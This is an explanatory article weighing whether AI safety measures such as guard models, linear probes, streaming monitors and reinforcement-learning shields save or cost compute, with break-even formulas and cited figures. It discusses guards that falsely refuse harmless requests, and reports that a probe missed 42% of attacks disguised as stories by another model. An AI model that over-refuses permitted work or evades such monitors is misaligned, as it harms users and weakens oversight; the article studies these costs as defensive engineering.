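# Do AI safety measures save compute? The evidence for and against

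## What it means to say that safety saves compute

AI safety measures are techniques that make an AI system less likely to cause harm, such as a filter that screens requests to a chatbot or a rule that stops a robot from driving into a wall. Most of them require extra computing, which developers usually accept as necessary for safety. But researchers and vendors claim that some measures reduce the total computing power (compute, for short) that a system uses. If that is true of a measure, even a company that doesn't care about safety has a reason to adopt it. Whether it is true depends a good deal on which uses of compute the person making the claim counted.

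### Where the compute goes

Training sets the many numbers, called parameters, that make up a modern AI model, and the developer pays for it once per version. Inference is running the finished model, and somebody pays for it at every request. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) reports that cumulative inference costs are comparable to the initial cost of training, and in some cases higher. A safety measure can therefore save or waste compute in either training or inference, and it may well save compute in one while wasting it in the other. For example, a measure that shortens training can still add work to every answer the model gives afterwards.

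Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Inference on such a model has two phases. In prompt processing, which engineers call prefill, the model takes in the whole prompt in one parallel pass. In decoding it writes the answer one token at a time, and each new token needs another full run of the model. To avoid redoing earlier work, the system keeps intermediate results for every token so far in a store called the key-value cache. Ho, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention*, compare this cache to a private notebook that gains one entry per token and that the model rereads in full at every step. (Some newer designs read only part of it.)

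Reading a token and writing a token take about the same amount of arithmetic, roughly 2 FLOPs for each parameter the model uses on that token, where a FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. But writing a token takes much longer. During prompt processing, the chip works on many tokens in parallel, which keeps its arithmetic units busy. During decoding, it can spend most of its time fetching parameters and cache entries from memory. *Benchmarking locally hosted language models for journal editorial work on a compact desktop workstation* (2026) gives timings for a 27-billion-parameter model that checked a manuscript against a list of guidelines. The model read 13,029 tokens in 16.9 seconds and wrote 19,219 tokens in 580.6 seconds, or about 1.3 milliseconds per token read and 30 milliseconds per token written.

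The gap between the compute needed to write a token and to read one also widens as the text gets longer, because the model's stored record of the text grows too. Su, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, estimate that writing one token takes $\gamma L$ times as much compute as reading one, where $L$ is the number of tokens already in the context and $\gamma$ depends on the model and the chip. For Qwen3-32B, an open model, on an Nvidia H100 chip, they calculate $\gamma = 0.002$. Writing a token then takes as much compute as reading 5 when the context holds 2,500 tokens, and as much as reading 100 when it holds 50,000. Commercial price lists are simpler. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, a flat ratio of 5.

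Long answers take a lot of compute, so cutting one short can save a lot. The saving is smaller when the prompt is long and the answer would have been brief. For a peer review on the same desktop machine, the same model processed 78,983 tokens of material and generated only 3,505. Decoding took 59% of the time, compared with 97% in the guideline check.

### How a safety measure could reduce the work

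The claims rest mainly on four mechanisms.

- Action pruning applies to agents that choose among actions, above all in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trying things and receiving rewards. A component called a shield, or action mask, removes the unsafe actions from the agent's options, so the agent wastes no trials on them and may learn sooner.
- Early refusal means that the system recognises a harmful request before the model answers, or soon after it starts, and returns a short refusal. The saving is the long answer that the model never wrote, minus the cost of checking every request, including the harmless ones.
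- Constrained decoding rules out, at each step, any token that would break a given rule or grammar. It can save compute when the system would otherwise have produced invalid output, thrown it away and tried again.
- Distillation trains one model, usually a smaller one, to imitate the outputs of another, for instance of a large guard model (a separate model that judges whether a request or an answer is harmful). The small copy is cheaper to run on each request, though somebody first has to pay for the large model's outputs and for the training of the copy.

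### The alignment tax

The alignment tax, or safety tax, is what a developer loses by building a safe system instead of an otherwise similar unsafe one. Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022), written while he was at OpenAI, divides it into three kinds. A performance tax is the capability an aligned model loses on some task compared with the unaligned one. A development tax is the researchers' time, payment for human feedback, and compute that go into aligning the model. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay before the model is ready for use. Leike guesses that developing InstructGPT, the version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3. He estimates that the alignment work took about nine months the first time and about three months for a later model, when the infrastructure was already in place.

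Leike also proposes stating the performance tax in compute. Suppose alignment lowers a model's performance on some task from $Z$ to $Z'$. If the aligned model needs $T\%$ more inference compute to climb back to $Z$, the tax is $T\%$. A model that must always write two answers and keep the better one pays 100%. A model that needs four attempts on a tenth of its tasks, and one attempt on the rest, uses $0.1 \times 4 + 0.9 \times 1 = 1.3$ times the original compute and pays 30%. (Leike writes 40% for this case, which seems to be a slip: he counts all four attempts as extra, but the model would have made one of them anyway.)

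A guard model fits this scheme slightly awkwardly because it need not make the main model worse. Comparing the main model's benchmark scores before and after adding the guard would then show no tax. But the guard runs on every request, so it seems natural to count its work as extra inference compute for the same performance.

A negative alignment tax means that the safer system is cheaper or more capable than the less safe one. Leike allows for this, since alignment training sometimes raises benchmark scores. People who discuss alignment taxes, negative or positive, mostly mean effects on capability, as in the LessWrong essay *The case for a negative alignment tax*. Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, observes that researchers use the phrase informally to mean "some capability was lost", and that it had no mathematical definition. Young supplies one, which does not include compute,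 by treating safety and capabilities as directions in the space of a model's internal activations. The tax rate is $\tau = \lVert P_C v^* \rVert^2$, the squared length of the safety direction $v^*$ after projection onto the space $C$ that the capability directions span. At $\tau = 0$ a developer can increase safety without affecting those capabilities, and at $\tau = 1$ any gain in safety changes them too.

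Leike's conversion can also be run in reverse, to express a capability gain as a compute saving. If the safer model scores higher than the old one, an operator could switch to a smaller model, or generate fewer attempts per task, and get the old score with less compute. An operator who keeps the same model and settings gets a better product but saves no compute.

### Four meanings of "safety for free"

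People who say that a safety measure uses no extra compute, or even saves compute, may be making any of four claims. Suppose a chatbot service uses 100 units of compute a day with no safeguards.

- The measure lowers the total bill. A filter uses 2 units and prevents 5 units' worth of answers, so the service now uses 97.
- The measure adds nothing that anyone can measure. A linear probe, which is a very small classifier that reads activations the main model has already computed, adds 0.01 units to a total that drifts by 1 or 2 from day to day.
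- The measure is cheaper than an earlier safety measure. A guard model that used 25 units gives way to one that uses 5, and the bill falls from 125 to 105.
- The measure costs compute and repays it in some other form. The bill rises to 110, and in return the company gets a more capable model or avoids some harm.

Only the filter saves compute in the strict sense, though the other measures may still be well worth having. The replacement guard saves 16% compared with the old guard but adds 5% compared with no guard. If the law or the company's own policy requires some guard, the old one is the right baseline and the 16% is a real saving. The figure is misleading when quoted as evidence that guarding a chatbot takes less compute than not guarding it.

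Even the filter's 3% counts as a saving only if the service does the same useful work as before. Refusing harmless requests also reduces compute, so these false refusals have to count as lost output. The compute used to build the filter has to be counted too. Whether a safety measure saves enough to make up for these losses depends on the requests the service receives.

### Why the units disagree

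FLOPs are the most portable unit because a count of arithmetic operations does not depend on the machine. Regulators also use them. The EU presumes that a model carries systemic risk once it crosses $10^{25}$ FLOPs, and a provider may estimate the figure from either chip usage or the model's architecture, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). But FLOPs don't measure the time a chip spends waiting for memory. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) points out that a model with few FLOPs may not be fast, and that authors can make a method look efficient, perhaps unintentionally, by reporting only the measures that favour it.

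Token counts are easy to collect but also easy to misinterpret. Writing a token takes more compute than reading one, and tokens from models of different sizes are not comparable. A guard model with 1 billion active parameters does about a thirtieth of the arithmetic per token that a 31-billion-parameter model does, so a total that adds their tokens together has no clear meaning.

Latency is the time one request takes, and throughput is the amount of work a system completes per unit of time. Dehghani and colleagues give the example of a machine that processes a batch of 100 items in one second. Its throughput is 100 items per second and its latency is one second, not a hundredth of one. Language models run in batches too, and that is where most of the disagreement between units comes from. For the simplest case, a single chip with short prompts, Erdil gives

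$$\text{time per token} = \max\left(\frac{pN}{B},\ \frac{2Nb}{C}\right), \qquad \text{chip-seconds per token} = \frac{\text{time per token}}{b}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $p$ the bytes per parameter, $B$ the memory bandwidth, $C$ the arithmetic speed and $b$ the number of conversations in the batch. The first term in the brackets is the time to fetch the parameters from memory, which happens once per step however many conversations share it. The second is the time to do the arithmetic, which grows with the batch. The two overlap, so a step takes as long as the slower one.

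Ho and colleagues assume that an Nvidia B200 chip sustains 5.6 terabytes and 0.9 quadrillion operations per second. At those rates, for a 31-billion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter, fetching the parameters takes 11.1 milliseconds and the arithmetic takes 0.07 milliseconds per conversation. Each step therefore lasts 11.1 milliseconds for any batch of up to about 160 conversations.

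Suppose 100 conversations share this chip and a safety filter removes 20 of them. FLOPs and tokens both fall by a fifth, but the step still takes 11.1 milliseconds, so the chip is busy for as long as before. The filter saves chip time only if the operator fills the empty places with other work or uses fewer chips. On a chip that already has more work than it can handle, the same filter would free up capacity immediately.

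Load has a large effect on the cost of each token. Patil (2026), in *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*, ran the open model Mixtral 8x7B on the same pair of rented chips at different loads. A million output tokens cost $15.25 at one request per second and $0.87 at 25 requests per second. Prices also depend on how quickly the customer wants results. Anthropic's *Claude Platform* page lists up to 2.5 times the speed for twice the standard price on two of its models, and Anthropic's documentation from October 2025 listed a 50% discount for customers willing to wait for bulk processing. A saving in dollars may therefore reflect load or the customer's willingness to wait more than any change in the amount of computation.

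Developers sometimes have to choose between reducing latency and saving compute. OpenAI's *Guardrails* documentation, for developers who build software agents on its models, describes two ways to run a safety check on a user's request. By default, the check runs alongside the main model. This shortens the user's wait, but if the check fails, the main model may already have used tokens on an answer that nobody will see. Alternatively, the main model can start only after the check has passed. Blocked requests then use none of the main model's tokens, but users whose requests pass wait longer. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends this second option when starting the main agent would be too costly or risky. Which option looks better therefore depends on whether a developer reports only latency or only tokens.

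While an agent waits for a tool such as web search, the server may discard the agent's key-value cache, and the model must then process the whole context again. Su and colleagues argue that counts of tokens or tool calls leave out this extra compute. A safety check that pauses an agent mid-task could presumably trigger the same recomputation, in which case counting only the check's own tokens would understate the compute it uses.

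Energy use follows another pattern because prompt processing draws high power briefly, while decoding draws lower power over many steps (*The Cost of Context*, 2026).

A common claim about training is that one method reaches a given score in half the steps another needs. Dehghani and colleagues warn that the faster method may not need less compute to reach a slightly higher score, because it may level off before getting there. The comparison also doesn't show that the slower method had to be slow if nobody tuned it for speed. Steps can also differ in how much computation they take. If a method halves the number of steps but adds a safety check that doubles the computation in each one, the total compute stays the same.

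## When a safety measure can pay for itself

The chatbot filter in the example above used 2 units of compute a day and prevented the use of 5. A real filter can match that only if it stops enough requests, stops them early, and uses little compute on the rest. A short formula connects these conditions and shows which figures a claimed saving depends on.

### The break-even formula

Let an average request cost 1 when the service has no safeguard. Five quantities then describe what the safeguard changes.

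- $o$ is the overhead: the compute that the safeguard adds, averaged over all requests.
- $q$ is the share of requests that it stops.
- $r$ is what a stopped request would have cost if it had run to the end, relative to the average request.
- $s$ is the share of that cost that stopping avoids.
- $k$ is the cost of retries per stopped request, for instance when the user rewords the question and tries again.

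Every request now costs $o$ more. Each stopped request avoids $rs$ and adds back $k$, and this happens for a share $q$ of requests. The net change in compute per request is therefore

$$\Delta = o - q(rs - k),$$

and the service saves compute when $\Delta$ is negative. Setting $\Delta$ to zero gives the share of requests that the safeguard must stop to break even:

$$q^* = \frac{o}{rs - k}, \qquad \text{provided } rs > k.$$

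If retries use all the compute that stopping requests saves, an increase in harmful traffic doesn't help the safeguard save compute overall. The safeguard also can't save compute overall if $q^*$ is above 1, because the service would have to stop more than all of its requests.

The value of $s$ depends heavily on when the guard acts. *SoK* (2025), a survey of defences against jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards), sorts these defences by whether they act before, during or after the model's answer. A filter that blocks a request before the model starts answering can avoid nearly all the computation, so $s$ is close to 1. A guard that waits for the complete answer may still protect the user, but $s = 0$ because the model has already generated the whole answer.

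### An illustration

The figures below come from different systems, so combining them shows only the rough size of the saving. *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that recognises harmful answers after 18% of their tokens on average, which gives $s = 0.82$. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on production traffic, so $q = 0.0005$. If we assume for now that stopped requests are of average size and that nobody retries ($r = 1$, $k = 0$), stopping early saves $0.0005 \times 0.82 = 0.00041$, or about 0.041% of compute.

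Running a guard also uses compute. *PGuard* (Lin, Wu et al., 2026) describes a guard built at Alibaba that reads the main model's activations and lowers the throughput of a 122-billion-parameter model by 0.82–2.26%. If we take 1.5% as typical, the guard uses about 37 times as much compute as early stopping saves. It would break even only if the service stopped 1.8% of its traffic, or one request in 55.

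A linear probe does much better. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, uses about 377,000 FLOPs per token. The model uses about 54 billion, so the overhead is roughly 0.0007%. The probe saves as much compute as it uses if it stops one request in 117,000. At a refusal rate of 0.05%, the net saving is 0.04%, or one chip in a fleet of 2,500.

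Even that small saving depends on the probe making the decision alone. In Anthropic's system, it sends about 5.5% of traffic to a second, larger classifier. That classifier would have to use less than 0.73% of an average request's compute each time it runs to preserve any of the saving. A 4-billion-parameter classifier uses about 15% as much compute per token as a 27-billion-parameter model. Running it on 5.5% of traffic would add 0.8% to total compute, about 20 times what early stopping saves. The gap is smaller in chip time, since a classifier mostly processes input. At the 0.215% escalation rate that Lin and colleagues measured on one set of harmless requests, the same classifier would add only 0.03%, but that would still use up most of the saving.

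Other guards add far more overhead. *ADTGuard* (2026) describes a streaming monitor that adds about 2.3 milliseconds per token to an 8-billion-parameter model, or 12.4% of the request time. *Stop Early, Spend Less* (Shu, Li and Xue, 2026) reports that running a separate moderation model after generation doubles inference compute. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) also says that monitoring everything could double compute if the monitor is about as capable as the main model.

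| Safeguard | Overhead | Share of requests it must stop ($r = 1$, $s = 0.82$, $k = 0$) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on a 27B model (Cunningham and colleagues) | 0.0007% | 0.0009% |
| Activation-based guard on a 122B model (Lin and colleagues) | 1.5% | 1.8% |
| Streaming monitor on an 8B model (*ADTGuard*) | 12.4% | 15% |
| Monitor as costly as the main model (Kramár and colleagues) | 100% | Impossible (122%) |

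The rows mix FLOPs, throughput and request time, so only the orders of magnitude are comparable.

A safety measure's percentage overhead on one system may not carry over to another, because systems differ in their own cost and running time. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) estimates that a filter against malicious instructions hidden in the data a model reads adds less than $0.0005 per task, whichever model it protects. That is 3.7% of the cost with GPT-5.1 and 1.0% with GPT-4o. But the filter increases running time more with GPT-4o (17.5%) than with GPT-5.1 (4.0%).

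### Why rare attacks limit the saving

A guard adds overhead to every request but can't save more than $qr$, the compute that the stopped requests would have used. With the figures above, a perfect detector that used no compute and recognised every attack immediately would save 0.05%. Detecting attacks after 9% of the answer instead of 18% raises the saving only from 0.041% to 0.046%.

*NeuroFilter* (2026), which proposes a probe to stop AI agents from leaking private data, makes the same base-rate argument: attacks are rare, so ordinary uninterrupted runs account for most of the overhead. In its timings, the probe took slightly longer than Llama Guard 4, a separate guard model, on requests that the filter interrupted, because a probe's runtime depends on the size of the main model. On ordinary requests the main model does that work anyway, while a separate guard adds an extra run. Timing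 only the blocked requests would therefore favor Llama Guard 4, even though it uses more compute in normal use.

Developers also keep $q$ low on purpose. Kramár and colleagues set their probe's alarm threshold by weighting false alarms on ordinary requests ten times as heavily as missed attacks. This seems sensible for a product with many innocent users, but stopping fewer requests saves less compute to offset what the guard uses.

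### Adversarial traffic

Research datasets contain far more harmful material than ordinary traffic. In the dataset that Li and colleagues built to train and test their monitor, 44% of the answers are harmful, and those answers contain 60% of the words. Stopping each harmful answer after 18% of its words would remove about 49% of all the words. With a guard that adds 1.5% to compute, the operator would still save 48%. At the production refusal rate, the same guard increases total compute by 1.46%.

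Some real services may fall in between. If 5% of the requests to a public chatbot were abusive, the guard would save 4.1% of compute and add 1.5%, for a net saving of 2.6%. An operator who sees a lot of abuse could therefore save compute with a guard that would only increase compute use elsewhere.

The same dataset gives a rough estimate of $r$. Harmful answers average 416 words, against 248 for harmless answers to harmless prompts, so $r$ is about 1.7 if compute is proportional to length. The break-even share for a 1.5% guard then falls from 1.8% to 1.1%. But many of the harmful answers came from a model without safety training, and a commercial model would refuse some of the same prompts, usually briefly. Harmless answers to harmful prompts average 163 words in the dataset. A filter that blocked those prompts outright would have $r = 0.66$ and $s$ near 1, and would need to block 2.3% of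 requests to break even. If the main model already refuses in a sentence or two, $r$ is lower still and the filter saves very little.

### Long agent runs

Stopping an agent that would have worked for hours avoids much more computation than stopping a chatbot's answer, but this helps a guard break even only if harmful runs are longer than the other work on the service. The formula accounts for the length of a run only through $r$, which is relative to the average request, so if every request starts a long run, $r$ is again about 1. If a harmful run uses 50 times as much computation as the average request, $rs = 41$, and a 1.5% guard breaks even by stopping 0.037% of requests.

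A long run also gives a monitor many chances to intervene. If a run has 100 steps and each has an independent 0.05% chance of triggering a stop, about 4.9% of runs end early. They stop roughly halfway through on average, which saves about 2.4% of compute, more than the 1.5% the guard adds. But if the stops are false alarms, the service discards half-finished work that users will probably request again.

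The best evidence for savings on agent runs comes from monitors that predict failure, which is much more common than misuse. *StopLoss* (2026) trains a monitor to stop coding agents that are unlikely to succeed. Compared with running every task to the end, this reduced the cost per retained success, including the cost of monitoring, by 4.5% on one benchmark, where the monitor kept 99.0% of the successful runs. On another benchmark, the reduction was 24.2% with one agent model and 30.6% with another. So early stopping can clearly save compute when a large share of runs would fail. Safety monitors that look for attacks can save much less because attacks are rare.

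### False refusals

The formula counts false refusals as savings too, so a guard can appear to save more compute because it makes more mistakes. The largest monitor that Li and colleagues tested wrongly stopped 2.3% of harmless answers. If one answer in 2,000 were harmful on a real service, the monitor would interrupt about 47 harmless answers for each harmful one, and $q$ would be 2.33%. If it also stopped the harmless answers after 18% of their tokens, it would avoid 1.9% of the compute. With a 1.5% overhead, total compute would appear to fall by 0.4%.

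A better measure divides the bill by the useful work that remains. If $f$ is the share of useful answers that the guard destroys, the cost per useful answer changes by the factor

$$\frac{1 + \Delta}{1 - f}.$$

In this case the factor is $0.996 / 0.977 = 1.019$. Each useful answer costs 1.9% more, although the total bill has gone down.

Results can also differ a lot between two sets of supposedly harmless traffic. Lin and colleagues tested variants of their guard on Alpaca, a collection of instructions, and WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, treating both as benign. The variants flagged 0.14–0.24% of the answers in Alpaca and 4.4–5.4% in WildChat. If the guard breaks even when it flags 1.8% of answers, it would use more compute than it saves on Alpaca and seem to save more than it uses on WildChat. Unless some of the WildChat answers were harmful, the saving on WildChat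 comes entirely from false refusals.

### Retries and prompt processing

What happens after a stop can affect compute use as much as the stop itself. Li and colleagues mention that the system can refuse, generate the answer again, or switch to another model. If it writes a full new answer of average length, then $k = 1$ and $rs - k = -0.18$. Each intervention then adds compute equal to 18% of a request, which is the part of the first answer that the system threw away. If the system refuses and half the users reword their question and get a full answer, $k = 0.5$ and the break-even share for a 1.5% guard rises to 4.7%. People with legitimate questions are probably more likely to try again, so false refusals may have a higher $k$ than correct ones.

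A monitor that checks the answer as the model generates it can't save the compute the model used on the prompt. If decoding accounts for a share $d$ of the request's compute and the monitor stops the answer after a fraction $t$, it saves a share $s = d(1 - t)$ of the request's compute. With $t = 0.18$, $s$ would be 0.80 for the journal guideline check described earlier ($d = 0.97$) and 0.48 for the peer review ($d = 0.59$). A guard that adds 1.5% to each request's compute would have to stop 1.9% of requests in the first case and 3.1% in the second to save as much compute as it uses.

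The guard's computation, however, often goes to processing the prompt. Lin and colleagues found that this was the main source of their guard's overhead. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a production guard that outputs a single token, allow or block, so almost all of its computation goes to processing input. About 93% of that input is a fixed preamble, and the server can cache and reuse its processed state, which cuts the overhead considerably. The guard must still process each new request, so long prompts tend to raise the overhead as well as shrink the saving.

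### One-off costs

Somebody also has to train and test the safeguard. If this costs $F$, measured in average requests, and the safeguard then serves $N$ requests, the net change per request becomes

$$\Delta_N = o + \frac{F}{N} - q(rs - k).$$

A safeguard that saves compute on each request recovers the compute used to set it up after $N^* = F / [q(rs - k) - o]$ requests. *GuardReasoner* (2025) reports training times for several guard models. The most compute-intensive took the equivalent of about 30 hours on one H100 chip. If an average request takes one chip-second, that is the same compute as 110,000 requests. A safeguard that took this much compute to train and had the linear probe's net saving of 0.04% would need about 270 million requests to recover it. The largest providers could reach that number quickly, but a small company might never reach it.

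$N$ counts only the requests that arrive before the safeguard needs replacing, so it may be smaller than the total traffic suggests. A guard that reads activations depends on the model it was trained with, so Lin and colleagues have to select layers and train again for every new main model, even within the same model family. Training data also affects $F$. When Kramár and colleagues trained a probe directly on very long prompts, it took 22 times as much compute as training on short ones. They avoided most of the extra compute by designing probes that learn from short prompts and still work on long ones, with almost the same error.

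### A checklist for testing a claim

- What is the baseline? A safeguard should get credit only for what it saves beyond a simpler alternative. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026) gives the example of a model that reasoned for 1,060 tokens about an arithmetic problem, although it had the right answer after 512. A fixed limit of 512 tokens would have halved the work without any monitor. (A limit of 256 would have produced a wrong answer.)
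- What traffic did the test use? *SentGuard* (2026) reports average savings of 64 to 451 tokens on different benchmarks, but only for unsafe answers. If one answer in 2,000 is unsafe, this comes to between 0.03 and 0.23 tokens per answer served.
- Does the figure cover the whole response? *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) separates the gross saving from the net saving, which subtracts the tokens written to test whether the model can stop. It doesn't charge for reading the test prompts, on the assumption that the server can reuse its cache. On a server that can't, the real saving would be smaller.
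- Does the set-up cost include failed attempts? Kramár and colleagues trained each type of probe from 100 random starting points and kept the best, so the compute for the other 99 belongs in $F$ as well.
- Is the cheaper system equally safe? *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) uses the term residual risk for the chance that harmful content gets past the guard. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected costs over 10,000 times less than using Gemini 2.5 Flash as a monitor, and its overall weighted error is close, at 2.6% against 2.0%. But it missed 42% of attacks that another model had disguised as stories, while Flash missed 21%. On a set of existing jailbreaks the probe was the better of the two.
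- Is it equally useful? In *BAGEN* (2026), agents stop when the model predicts that it can't finish the task. GPT-5.2 saved the most, 64% of the tokens on failed runs, but it also had the highest rate of abandoning runs that would have succeeded, at 6.6%. Opus saved 28%, with a rate of 2.2%. A ranking by tokens alone would put GPT-5.2 first, whereas cost per completed task might not.

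## Blocking unsafe actions in reinforcement learning and software agents

The safeguards in the previous section act on finished models. Shields can also act during training, and in several experiments shielded agents learned faster. But most of these comparisons don't include the shield's compute, and the benefit can disappear when the shield is removed.

### How a shield works

Researchers usually describe an agent's task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, the probability that an action in one state leads to another, and the rewards. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the agent tries to learn one that earns a high total reward. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents a toolkit that adds a shield to such a task in four steps.

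1. The user supplies a model of the environment, simplified to what matters for safety, such as the positions of the agent and of any lava.
2. The toolkit computes the risk of every action in every state.
3. The shield masks each action whose risk exceeds a threshold $\delta$. If every action exceeds it, the shield allows only the least risky.
4. The agent chooses among the remaining actions and learns from the rewards as usual.

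The risk of action $a$ in state $s$ is the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state if the agent takes $a$ and then acts as safely as possible:

$$\text{risk}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, u(s').$$

Here $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that the action leads to state $s'$, and $u(s')$ is the lowest probability of disaster that any policy can achieve from there. If a move has a 10% chance of ending in lava, its risk is at least 0.1, and a shield with $\delta = 0.01$ blocks it. (Constrained decoding masks tokens in much the same way.)

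Some learning algorithms can't use a mask. For these, the shield replaces any unsafe action the agent chooses with a safe one. Pranger and Könighofer warn that this may bias what the agent learns.

They tested the masking version in two small grid worlds, with five training runs per setting. In one, the agent crosses slippery ground next to lava. With thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, the shielded agents earned high rewards early and rarely fell in. The unshielded agent reached a reasonable reward but fell into the lava throughout training. In the other, an adversary patrols the grid, and the shield allowed no risk ($\delta = 0$). The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal, while the unshielded one never learned to avoid the adversary.

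The toolkit computes all the risks once, before training starts. Pranger and Könighofer say that this computation can be intensive. Their learning curves start after this step, so they show that the agent learned faster but not whether total compute fell.

### Why fewer actions can mean fewer samples

Suppose an untrained agent picks at random among four actions, one of which is always fatal. Its chance of surviving ten steps is $0.75^{10}$, or about 6%. If the goal is ten steps away, the agent rarely reaches it and so has almost no successes to learn from. With the fatal action masked, the agent always survives long enough to reach the goal, though it may still miss it by moving at random.

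The mathematical theory is less encouraging. It deals with constrained Markov decision processes, in which a policy has a reward score $V_r$ and also a safety score $V_c$ that should be at least $b$. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, ask how many samples an algorithm needs to find a policy whose reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. (A sample is one observed result of taking an action in a state.) They consider two versions of the problem. Relaxed feasibility allows a small violation, so the policy only needs $V_c \ge b - \varepsilon$. Strict feasibility demands $V_c \ge b$. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the numbers of samples are

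$$N_{\text{relaxed}} \approx \frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}, \qquad N_{\text{strict}} \approx \frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^5\varepsilon^2\zeta^2},$$

where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that is close to 1 when the distant future matters. The slack $\zeta$ is the amount by which the safest possible policy exceeds $b$.

Allowing small violations takes the same number of samples as having no constraint. Forbidding all violations multiplies that number by $1/((1-\gamma)^2\zeta^2)$, where $\zeta$ is the margin by which the safest policy clears the threshold. Vaswani and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this increase in the worst case. With $\gamma = 0.99$, scores run from 0 to 100. The factor is then about 100 if the margin is 10 points, and 10,000 if it is 1 point.

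The algorithm needs the extra samples to maintain a safety margin. Because it has only an estimate of the environment, it must aim slightly above $b$ to be sure of reaching $b$. Each unit of margin can reduce the reward by up to about $1/((1-\gamma)\zeta)$ units, so the margin must stay below roughly $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)\zeta$, and the estimate must be accurate to within that margin. Substituting this smaller error for $\varepsilon$ in the relaxed formula gives the strict one.

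These results assume a simulator that can sample any action in any state. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) finds the same gap between the relaxed and strict versions for agents that must learn by acting. In episodes of $H$ steps, the relaxed version needs about $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ samples, again as few as an unconstrained problem, and the strict version needs about $SAH^5/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$.

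So a constraint doesn't reduce the number of samples needed in these worst cases, and compute can rise even when that number stays the same. An unconstrained learner would solve one ordinary decision problem, but the algorithm that Vaswani and colleagues analyse solves a long series of them, changing the weight on safety after each.

A shield can do better than these bounds because it gives the agent information that the agent would otherwise have to discover. Both formulas are proportional to $A$, so an existing mask that removes half the actions in every state halves both bounds. The total should also include the work of building the model and computing the mask.

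### Faster learning, and what the comparisons leave out

Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, tested shields on agents that see only part of their surroundings. Their shield tracks every state the agent could be in and blocks any action that might lead from any of those states to disaster or a dead end. They used six grid tasks and five learning algorithms, some trained for 5,000 episodes (attempts at the task) and others for 100,000 steps.

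Shielded agents generally learned faster, most clearly in a maze with hidden traps. An unshielded agent moving at random crashed after about 12 steps on average. The shield prevented crashes, and the random agent reached the goal after about 47 steps. As a result, REINFORCE, an algorithm that learns from whole episodes, improved much faster with the shield.

But each shielded episode was about four times as long. If both agents kept moving at random, 5,000 episodes would take 235,000 steps with the shield and 60,000 without. Both agents improve during training, so the real gap is different, but counting episodes clearly favours the shield. Some of the benefit remains under a fairer count, since Carr and colleagues also saw faster learning in algorithms that trained for a fixed number of steps, though two of those algorithms still struggled to find the best policy.

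The shield helped little in other tasks. In one, the agent must evade a faster robot and reach an exit. A random agent succeeded about 1% of the time without the shield and 8% with it, so rewards remained rare. The shield also blocked moves that would seldom have caused a collision, and the learning curve barely improved.

A shield can make performance worse. In a task where a rover had to reach its goal without running out of fuel, the shield forced it to turn back and recharge. When episodes were very short, the unshielded rover did better because it risked running out of fuel and often arrived in under 13 steps. The difference faded in longer episodes.

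Carr and colleagues report the time needed to build each shield separately from the learning results. It ranged from 2 seconds for the maze, which has 37 states, to 167 seconds for a task with nearly 6,000. These times are short, especially since one shield can serve many training runs. Larger environments can take much longer because the work grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe the state.

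In *Safety Through Permissibility*, Politowicz, Mazumder and Liu (2024) avoid this work by having the user write simple rules. Their shield blocks both unsafe actions and actions that can't be part of the best policy. They ran each of three tasks five times.

- To balance a pole on a cart, the shielded agent needed 200 episodes. The same algorithm without a shield hadn't finished learning after 500.
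- To keep a car in its lane, the shielded agent needed 40 episodes, while the unshielded one struggled to find a solution.
- In the video game FlappyBird, the shielded agent needed 1,550 episodes and the unshielded one 1,750. This 11% reduction saved more than 20 hours of running time.

The rules take almost no compute to apply, so the 20 hours appear to be a real saving, but not all of it comes from safety.

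The FlappyBird rule makes the bird flap when it is below the gap and stops it from flapping when it is above, which is most of what a player needs to know. The rule reads the positions of the bird and the gap directly, while the unshielded agent had to infer them from pixels. A fairer baseline would give the unshielded agent the same information.

Politowicz and colleagues also compared two older kinds of shield. The agent learned FlappyBird fastest with a shield that looks ahead using a model, but its score levelled off lower. It failed to learn the game at all with a shield that computes its safe states in advance. Politowicz and colleagues attribute this failure partly to the agent crediting results to the action it had originally chosen, even when the shield had replaced that action.

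### What happens when the shield comes off

Some developers may want to use a shield only during training, to avoid running it afterwards. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) tests whether agents trained with a shield still behave safely without it. The agents play a two-player version of Snake, in which each snake must avoid colliding with itself and with the other snake.

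This shield runs during play, computing the risk of each turn at the next crossing while the snake moves along a corridor. Looking up to 17 steps ahead always took less than a second, but looking nearly 30 steps ahead took more than 10 seconds on average. For comparison, Könighofer and colleagues cite a similar game in which computing a shield in advance took about 6 hours on a notebook computer.

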